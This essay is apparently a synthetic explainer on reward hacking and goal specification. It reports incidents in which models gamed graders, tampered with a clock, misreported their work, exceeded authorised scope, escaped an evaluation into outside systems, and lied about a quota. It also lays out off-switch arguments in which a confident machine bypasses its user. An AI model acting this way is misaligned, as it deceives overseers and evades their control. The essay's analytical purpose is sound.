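| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | more than 270 | – |

Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures probably understates what the model could have done honestly, since a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also said that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the high rate may not be due to the model alone.

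OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but adds that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Three months later, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it reported its work.

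According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. An obstacle may be a bug the user wants fixed or a restriction the user wants kept, and an agent that gets better at overcoming bugs may also override restrictions. But Jain's account doesn't establish whether the model could tell that it lacked permission, so Astra is weaker evidence than o3 of a gap between knowledge and action.

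The most serious incident of the year happened in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How training could produce this

A language model learns much of what it knows about people's purposes by predicting text. Reinforcement learning then changes what the model does, using rewards from a *grader*, which may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another model. The grader can reward only what it checks, so if it accepts a shortcut, training makes the shortcut more likely, even if the model could have explained what was wrong with it.

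Suppose that a model attempts a hard coding task honestly 95 percent of the time and takes a shortcut the other 5 percent. The grader accepts 30 percent of the honest attempts and 90 percent of the shortcuts. In a simplified form of training, the model's next attempts have the same mix of honest work and shortcuts as the attempts that earned a reward. Then

new odds of a shortcut = old odds × (0.9 / 0.3)

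The odds that the model takes the shortcut start at 1 to 19 and triple every round. After four rounds they are 81 to 19, so it takes the shortcut 81 percent of the time.

A somewhat better grader would only slow this down. If it caught half of the shortcuts now accepted, it would still accept 45 percent of all shortcuts, compared with 30 percent of honest attempts. Shortcuts would become rarer only if it caught more than two thirds of those now accepted.

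These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated. But the formula has no term for what the model knows about the purpose. Such knowledge helps if it keeps the model from trying the shortcut, since training can't reward a shortcut the model never tries. Otherwise, a model may state the purpose correctly and still have learned to do whatever the grader accepts.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reinforcement learning has this effect. They compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, rewarding it for correct answers to problems such as maths and coding.

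The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model has to complete several tasks stored in files, but the file for one of them is empty. The prompt mentions that a program will loosely check whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the researchers tested separately from the pairs, read the checking program and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones.

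In all four pairs, the model with the additional training exploited the settings more often, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others, as one would expect if models learn this behavior in training that includes a lot of coding.

This is good evidence that the training matters, because each comparison starts from the same model. The reason is less clear. The training also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded actual cheating, as in the calculation above, or had given the models a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely. They do cite one direct link, Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code to fit particular tests partly because its training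 had rewarded this.

### Whether the models misunderstood

Some apparent cheating may be an honest mistake about what the user wants. In an ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace the old names of two settings in a piece of software with new ones. The altered test required the old name to take priority whenever both were present. The model wrote code that passed and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would keep working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. The explanation would have been good in many software projects, and another model checking for cheating accepted it.

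*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of cheating in games, argues that most of the cheating is deliberate, partly because a model that cheats once almost always cheats again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but a model that had misunderstood a rule would also keep breaking it. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. Some models acknowledged the rules and dismissed legitimate moves before making an illegitimate one, so they had not simply missed the rules.

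*BAITBENCH* (2026) indicates how common such awareness is. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that ended in reward hacking. In 291 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, the agent questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway, much like the models that noticed the problem with moving sand in a funnel but still planned the trips.

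Those 113 runs, about a sixth of the total, are the clearest cases of acting against a known purpose. The 291 runs are harder to interpret, because an agent that openly describes a shortcut as a success has noticed the shortcut but may not have considered it illegitimate. Another language model sorted the runs, so the exact numbers depend on its judgement.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a slight tendency for models to cheat more when they reasoned for longer. All six models they tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. If the cheating were mostly carelessness, more reasoning should have reduced it. It did so in at least one setting for every model, so some of the cheating may have been careless.

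### What o3's answer is worth

The ten answers METR got from o3 are weaker evidence than they seem. Asking whether some conduct matched the user's intentions suggests that it did not. A model could also answer no just by reading the record of what it had done, without having considered the user's intentions at the time. A useful control would be to ask o3 the same question after runs in which it had worked honestly. If it also said no after those runs, the original answers would mean very little.

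o3's accounts of its own conduct are also unreliable. OpenAI's report describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, gave an agent 100 computing credits and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500 and, when a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, falsely reported that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue its goal, so the case doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

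o3 tampered with a clock and later stated that the user would object, which shows that it had the knowledge the boat agent lacked. The Decoder, reporting on METR's findings, wrote that o3 appeared willing to mislead evaluation systems. That may be right, but this evidence does not establish a motive. To find out whether knowing the user would object affected o3's behavior, researchers need evidence from before the act, such as the model's written reasoning, or an experiment that tests whether changing the instructions changes the behavior.

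### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

The loosest instruction in ImpossibleBench told models to implement the specification and pass all the tests, but it was impossible to do both. Many programmers would have had to guess which of the two mattered more. Without the words about passing all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time, though a model could have taken the remaining instruction not to modify the tests as a sign that the tests were correct.

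GPT-5's cheating rate on the puzzles fell to 1 percent once the researchers explained what to do about a faulty test, so ambiguous instructions could explain its earlier cheating. But o3 still cheated in a third of the puzzles after the same explanation. Ambiguity also can't explain the behavior of the Claude models that edited tests despite an explicit order to leave them alone.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may be ambiguous in ways they did not notice. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt tells the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and a model could reasonably conclude that the user wants the points. The researchers argue that in most settings at least one model rarely cheated, so the intended behaviour can't have been too hard to work out.

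The researchers also told the models not to use the specific exploit in each setting. This almost eliminated cheating in the sales setting but had less effect in the two coding settings. Cheating rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The researchers point out that in practice a user would rarely know which exploit to forbid.

General reminders may do less. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that drew attention to validity reduced Claude Opus 4.6's rate of reward hacking by 5.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. METR also tried several wordings with o3 in 2025, and none solved the problem.

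No single explanation therefore fits all the cases. Unclear instructions and the lack of a way to stop probably explain much of GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench, but not the behavior of agents that break an explicit ban or submit work after questioning its validity.

The best evidence of what a model took into account is the reasoning it writes before it acts, but developers could easily make that evidence unreliable. If they penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, it might learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI avoids training against a model's written reasoning and that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

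## What follows for giving goals to machines

A grader that accepts shortcuts is a recent example of a much older problem, in which a machine pursues a measure of success that turns out to leave out something important. People worried about this long before any machine could follow a written instruction, and they had folk tales to draw on.

### Wishes that come true

The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied those tales to computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and must therefore stay under their control. Checkers programs that learned from experience could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He described a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. Its owner might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning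 that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another example, a machine learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points with a policy that destroys the country.

Wiener's best-known sentence is about machines that people can't effectively interfere with once they have started, because the machines act too fast and irrevocably. People who use such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The warehouse owner in the example goes bankrupt because the objective was wrong and the correction came too late. An owner who checks the warehouse every Friday can survive a badly chosen objective.

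Stuart Russell prefers the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, blames the king's inaccurate account of his own preferences, since his wish also applied to his food and his daughter. Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system can set n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may hate the result. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a household robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat.

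Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, gave a longer example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes whatever its user specifies more likely to happen. The user's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The device doesn't take requests in English, so the user shows it her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

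If the user rules out explosions, the woman in the building falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new exception still allows other disasters, because the user wanted her alive, healthy, untraumatised and in touch with her family, but specified only her distance from the building. A human rescuer doesn't need the exceptions because they would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish "smaller than an entire human morality" is safe, and that the only safe genie is one that judges outcomes as its user would.

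In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, meaning that a system meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his examples, a system given the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins, and one given the goal of making them happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom added that the system might understand that its programmers meant something else, but it would still pursue the goal they had written and use its knowledge of what they meant only when that helped achieve it.

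### What a strong optimiser gives up

Some invented numbers for Wiener's factory show how a more capable machine can do more damage with the same objective. The factory has a budget of 100, and the machine's score is the amount it spends on making bottles. The owner also needs working furnaces, so the factory's real value depends on maintenance too:

value = production × maintenance / 100

At the start, the factory spends 20 on production and 40 on maintenance, and wastes the other 40.

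| What the machine can redirect to production | Production (the score) | Maintenance | Waste | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| The waste | 60 | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| The waste and half of maintenance | 80 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score goes up in every row, but the value triples while there is waste to cut and then falls to zero. An owner who had tried only the weaker machine would reasonably have concluded that the score was a good measure and bought the stronger machine.

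The best split, 50 and 50, gives a value of 25. The owner could get this split by adding maintenance to the score, though the machine may then sacrifice something else that the score omits, such as the river behind the factory. A rule against spending less than 40 on maintenance would give 24, nearly as good, but the owner has to think of the rule first. The owner could also review the factory regularly and change the score when the value starts to drop. As in Wiener's condition, this works only if the review comes before the machine has emptied the maintenance budget.

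Russell wrote that a system will "often" go to extremes, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions how often. The claim is likely to hold when the objective is to maximise something, but not obviously when a plausible value is enough. If the owner wants exactly 60 spent on production, the machine can get there by cutting only waste, or by taking all 40 from maintenance and leaving the waste where it is, and both score the same. Asking for precision is also dangerous, as the title suggests. A machine that has to hit 60 every month with as little variation as possible can always do slightly better by gaining more control over its suppliers, its staff and eventually the owner.

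### Learning the goal from people

In all these stories, the machine treats its objective as a complete account of what people want. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley instead proposed machines that stay uncertain about what people want, treat any objective they receive as evidence of it, and learn more from what people do.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed one version in 2017, called *inverse reward design*. Designers write an objective with certain situations in mind, and usually check that it works in those. The machine therefore calculates which true goals would have made this objective a sensible choice there:

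P(true goal | written objective) ∝ P(true goal) × exp(β × V) / Z

V is how well the behaviour produced by the written objective would have served the true goal in the designer's situations. β is how reliably designers choose good objectives. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the objectives the designer could have written, with V judged by the same true goal. Dividing by Z favours goals that the written objective would have served better than the other possible objectives.

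Suppose a designer tests a robot on a map of dirt paths and grass, and penalises it for crossing grass. The map contains no lava, so the designer forgets about lava and the objective gives it no penalty. The robot can treat the grass penalty as evidence that the designer minds grass. If the designer didn't, objectives without the penalty would have worked at least as well, which makes Z larger and a goal that ignores grass less probable. The robot can't learn anything about lava from the missing penalty. With this objective or any other the designer could have written, it would have behaved the same way on that map whether lava was harmless or fatal. V and Z are therefore the same in both cases, and the robot's estimate of the danger of lava doesn't change.

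If the robot then meets lava, it might assume an even chance that crossing is harmless and saves 4 points of travel, or destroys the robot and loses 100 points. Crossing is worth (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 100) = −48 points on average, so the robot goes around. A robot that took the objective literally would count only the 4 points. In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible goals, which mostly kept it out of the lava. The same caution could keep it away from a harmless puddle that the designer had also forgotten.

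In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine keeps learning about it while it works. Because they share the payoff, both benefit when the machine observes the person and the person is easy to understand.

Russell gives a simple example in *Human Compatible*. Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Robbie, the robot, knows only that θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

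Suppose a paperclip is worth $0.48 to Harriet and a staple $0.52. If she worked alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.04, rather than one of each, worth $1. But if Robbie sees two staples, it will make 90 more, for a total of 92 × $0.52 = $47.84. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 more of each, for a total of $51. So Harriet makes one of each. If a paperclip is worth θ dollars and a staple 1 − θ, the solution to the game has her do this whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, and Robbie can take it as a sign that she values the two about equally. The reasoning is much like that in the rational speech act model, except that Harriet signals with the items she makes instead of with words.

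### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used this approach to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The machine can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action and let the user allow it or switch the machine off, which is worth 0.

Act at once: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2

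Do nothing: 0

Let an informed user decide: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The informed user allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The machine's payoff is the user's payoff, so the machine does best by leaving the switch alone. This result depends on the machine's uncertainty. If the machine were certain that the action was worth +10, acting and asking would both be worth 10, and it would gain nothing from the switch.

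Real users make mistakes, but if the user decides wrongly one time in five, letting them decide is still the best option, worth (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 20) = 3.2. It is better than doing nothing as long as the user is wrong less than three times in seven.

A sufficiently confident machine would act at once instead of deferring to the user. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting at once is worth 30p − 20, and deferring to a user who errs one time in five is worth 12p − 4. Acting at once is therefore better when p is above 8/9, or about 0.89. For a machine that is 95 percent sure, the expected value is 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from deferring, so it would bypass the user. The user gains on average if that confidence is justified, but an overconfident machine bypasses the user in exactly the cases where they most need the switch. Ryan Carey raised a related objection in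 2017, showing that a machine with a mistaken model of what people might want can lose its reason to defer.

The calculation also makes other assumptions that may not hold. It ignores the time an interruption takes, as in the case of the shop owner with duplicate customers, and it assumes that the user sees everything relevant. In 2025 Andrew Garber and colleagues, including Russell, published a version of the game in which the machine and the user have different information. Even when the user was perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes had the machine act without giving the user a chance to stop it. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information could make the machine defer less.

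Yudkowsky's main objection is that once a machine has taken in all the evidence it can get about what people want, it learns nothing more by asking them, so it will act on its own estimate even if they object. If the right goal was never among those it considered, more evidence will only make it surer of a wrong one. A designer can try to include every goal people might have, but would have to do so without knowing what those goals are. Wiener described a more general form of this difficulty in 1960, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

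The machine also has to learn from people's behaviour, which is often a poor guide to what they want. Someone who presses the snooze button five times before a flight doesn't necessarily want to miss it. To work out what people want, the machine needs a model of how they fall short of their own goals, and there is no consensus on one. If it serves several people who want different things, it also needs a way to weigh their wishes against each other.

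For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because the machine has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, which helps a player construct buildings in the computer game Minecraft without seeing the design. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. A neural network predicts the player's next actions and which results would earn a reward, and a search procedure like those used for chess and Go uses these predictions to plan. The system did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

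This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. Minecraft is still an easy place to learn, since a misplaced block does little harm and the player's goal is a definite arrangement of blocks. When an assistant answers someone's email, the person's possible goals are much harder to specify.

### The dispute that language models opened

The robot that cooks the cat does not know that people love their pets. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could have explained that they do. People soon disagreed about whether this ability made old stories like this one less worrying.

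In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguishes two ways an instruction can fail. It may not capture what the speaker wants, or it may capture this and the recipient may still not act on it. He argues that the writers at MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 was evidence that the first was easier than they had thought.

Barnett argues that GPT-4 not only understands people but can also judge whether an outcome is good, usually about as sensibly as an average person. Anyone can ask for these judgments and read them, so they could serve as the objective that nobody had managed to write down. The factory owner wouldn't need a formula for value, and could instead use a model to judge that spending nothing on maintenance is a bad idea. Barnett adds that GPT-4 generally followed instructions as users intended, but he explicitly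 doesn't claim that it cared about human values.

He cites a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares to show that MIRI had expected trouble with the first problem. Soares used the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about.

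Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people want. He wrote that the complexity of human wishes matters because all that detail has to get into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The finished machine might well include them, but the lack of them was never what stopped people from building one. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay had never been about what an AI could not understand.

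Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had summed up this position in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In the passage Barnett quotes, he argues that programmers write a system's first objective before they fully understand human values. The system may later become clever enough to see what they meant, but it will go on pursuing what they wrote. They could try telling it to adopt the intended values as soon as it understands them, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, and could get it wrong in the same way. MIRI's technical agenda compared this to contraception, which people keep using after they learn that sex evolved for reproduction.

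MIRI's older writings partly support both accounts. The agenda clearly says that understanding the intended goals is not enough, but also that writing out people's full intentions for a machine would be "implausible if not impossible", the difficulty Barnett thinks has shrunk. Bensinger accepts that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. But Barnett says that what they once believed matters far less than whether their present arguments are right.

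The strongest argument on MIRI's side is a proposed explanation of why goals should be harder to instil than knowledge. A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* says that reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that is wrong about chemistry makes bad predictions, and correcting them tends to improve its reasoning about other subjects. But a system may have the wrong goal and still predict just as well. For example, a system might aim to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and work out that it can do so only by pleasing its trainers. In training it would behave just like a system that wanted to help, so the trainers would reward it just as much.

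Another commenter objects that developers choose what to reward, so they can make bad behaviour reduce the system's reward as much as a false belief does. Corrections can also become finer over time. Once a system has learned not to lie, for example, trainers can teach it the rare exceptions. This is a good answer for any behaviour that trainers can see and grade, but it doesn't address the system that calculates pi, which behaves well until it no longer has to. That example shows that training could fail to weed out such a system, but not how likely training is to produce one.

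Participants in the thread also disagree about whether a model's judgments would be useful as an objective. A program that asks GPT-4 what is good is very short, but so is a program that phones a random stranger and asks them. A defender of Barnett's view answers that the stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's knowledge of what people want is part of the same system that decides what to do. That is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will use the knowledge. The agents that could report two matching reservations and still cancelled the one they saw also had their knowledge and decision-making in one system.

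A strong optimiser would also be far more likely than a user with a question to run into mistakes in those judgments. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in a thousand. Its answer about a single plan is very probably right, but if a machine searches a million plans for the one with the highest rating, about a thousand will have wrong ratings, and a terrible plan may well come out on top. One commenter who sides with MIRI grants that current language models do care about people's preferences, and doubts only that they would still do so under such strong optimisation. The commenter would reconsider if developers could make a model that resists *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

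The two sides expect different things from more capable systems. Barnett predicted that models would keep following the intent of ordinary instructions and would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. He was also willing to bet that they would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares also expect models' understanding to improve, so high scores on tests of understanding don't count against their view. They predict that a system can still fail to act on what it understands. A participant in the thread suggests that, on their view, ordinary training will stop working once systems make plans that people can't supervise. It may then be too late to learn from the failure, because the system's action may have killed the people who would have marked it as bad.

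Barnett's view has held up well for ordinary requests. Models' judgments about broken rules now closely match people's, and a chatbot that flooded the room when asked for a full cauldron would be unusual. Reward hacking fits the other side's view better. The model o3 tampered with a clock, though it could afterwards identify this as something its user would not have wanted. But people caught the tampering, and giving models clearer instructions or a way to stop greatly reduced cheating in some of them. Barnett's view would gain support if such behaviour became rarer as developers improved their graders, even on long and difficult tasks. The case for alarm would be stronger if it kept returning in each more capable model despite their efforts.

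### Three ways to convey a goal

The owner of the bottle factory could give the machine a formal objective, a list of commands or a description in plain language.

| | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal objective | A formula for bottles sold minus costs | The machine sacrifices whatever the formula leaves out |
| List of commands | "Start the line at eight. Stop at 10,000 bottles." | Something happens that no command covers, or a command runs when it shouldn't |
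| Plain-language description | "Keep our customers supplied without going broke." | The machine misreads the description, or reads it correctly and acts on something else |

A formal objective is the best choice when it covers everything that matters, as the rules of checkers do. The machine can then find solutions that its designer never thought of, and anyone can check its score. In a factory, the formula leaves out some things that matter, and an equally inventive machine finds solutions that exploit those gaps.

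A machine that follows commands is easier to predict than one that pursues a goal. If it only starts and stops the line, it won't sacrifice the furnaces for a higher score, because it has no score to raise. But it can't serve the owner's purpose when circumstances change. If every customer cancels, it still starts the line at eight. The owner has to foresee each situation and write a command for it, as the developers of the original Siri did.

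A plain-language description conveys far more of what the owner leaves unsaid. "Without going broke" covers the cancelled orders, the furnaces and the warehouse full of bottles, if the model makes the connection. The owner can't be sure in advance that it will, and a small change in wording may change what it does. The model might also mistake other people's words for the owner's instructions. If the machine reads the factory's email, for example, a supplier could tell it to double the next order.

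Describing a goal in words still relies on the other two methods. Developers train language models with numerical rewards, so a model's tendency to follow a description comes partly from a formal objective, and faults in that objective can affect it. An agent also acts through programmed tools, such as one for placing orders, and each works much like a command. Even with an excellent description, the owner may get bad results because the grader rewarded shortcuts in training, or because the ordering tool doesn't show which orders are already on their way.

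An owner can also combine the methods, using a description for the purpose, a formula for what the factory can measure, such as cost per bottle, and fixed limits on actions that would be hard to undo. Ordinary software can enforce a limit, for instance by blocking transfers out of the maintenance budget unless the owner approves them. The limit then holds however the model interprets the description.

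*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar case about the system's own motivations. It argues that safety will depend mostly on whether an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue, and that an AI can do this without wanting the same long-term outcomes as people. If that is right, developers need to give it much less than Yudkowsky's "entire human morality". They would still have to ensure that it refuses in every dangerous situation it meets, including ones nobody thought to test.
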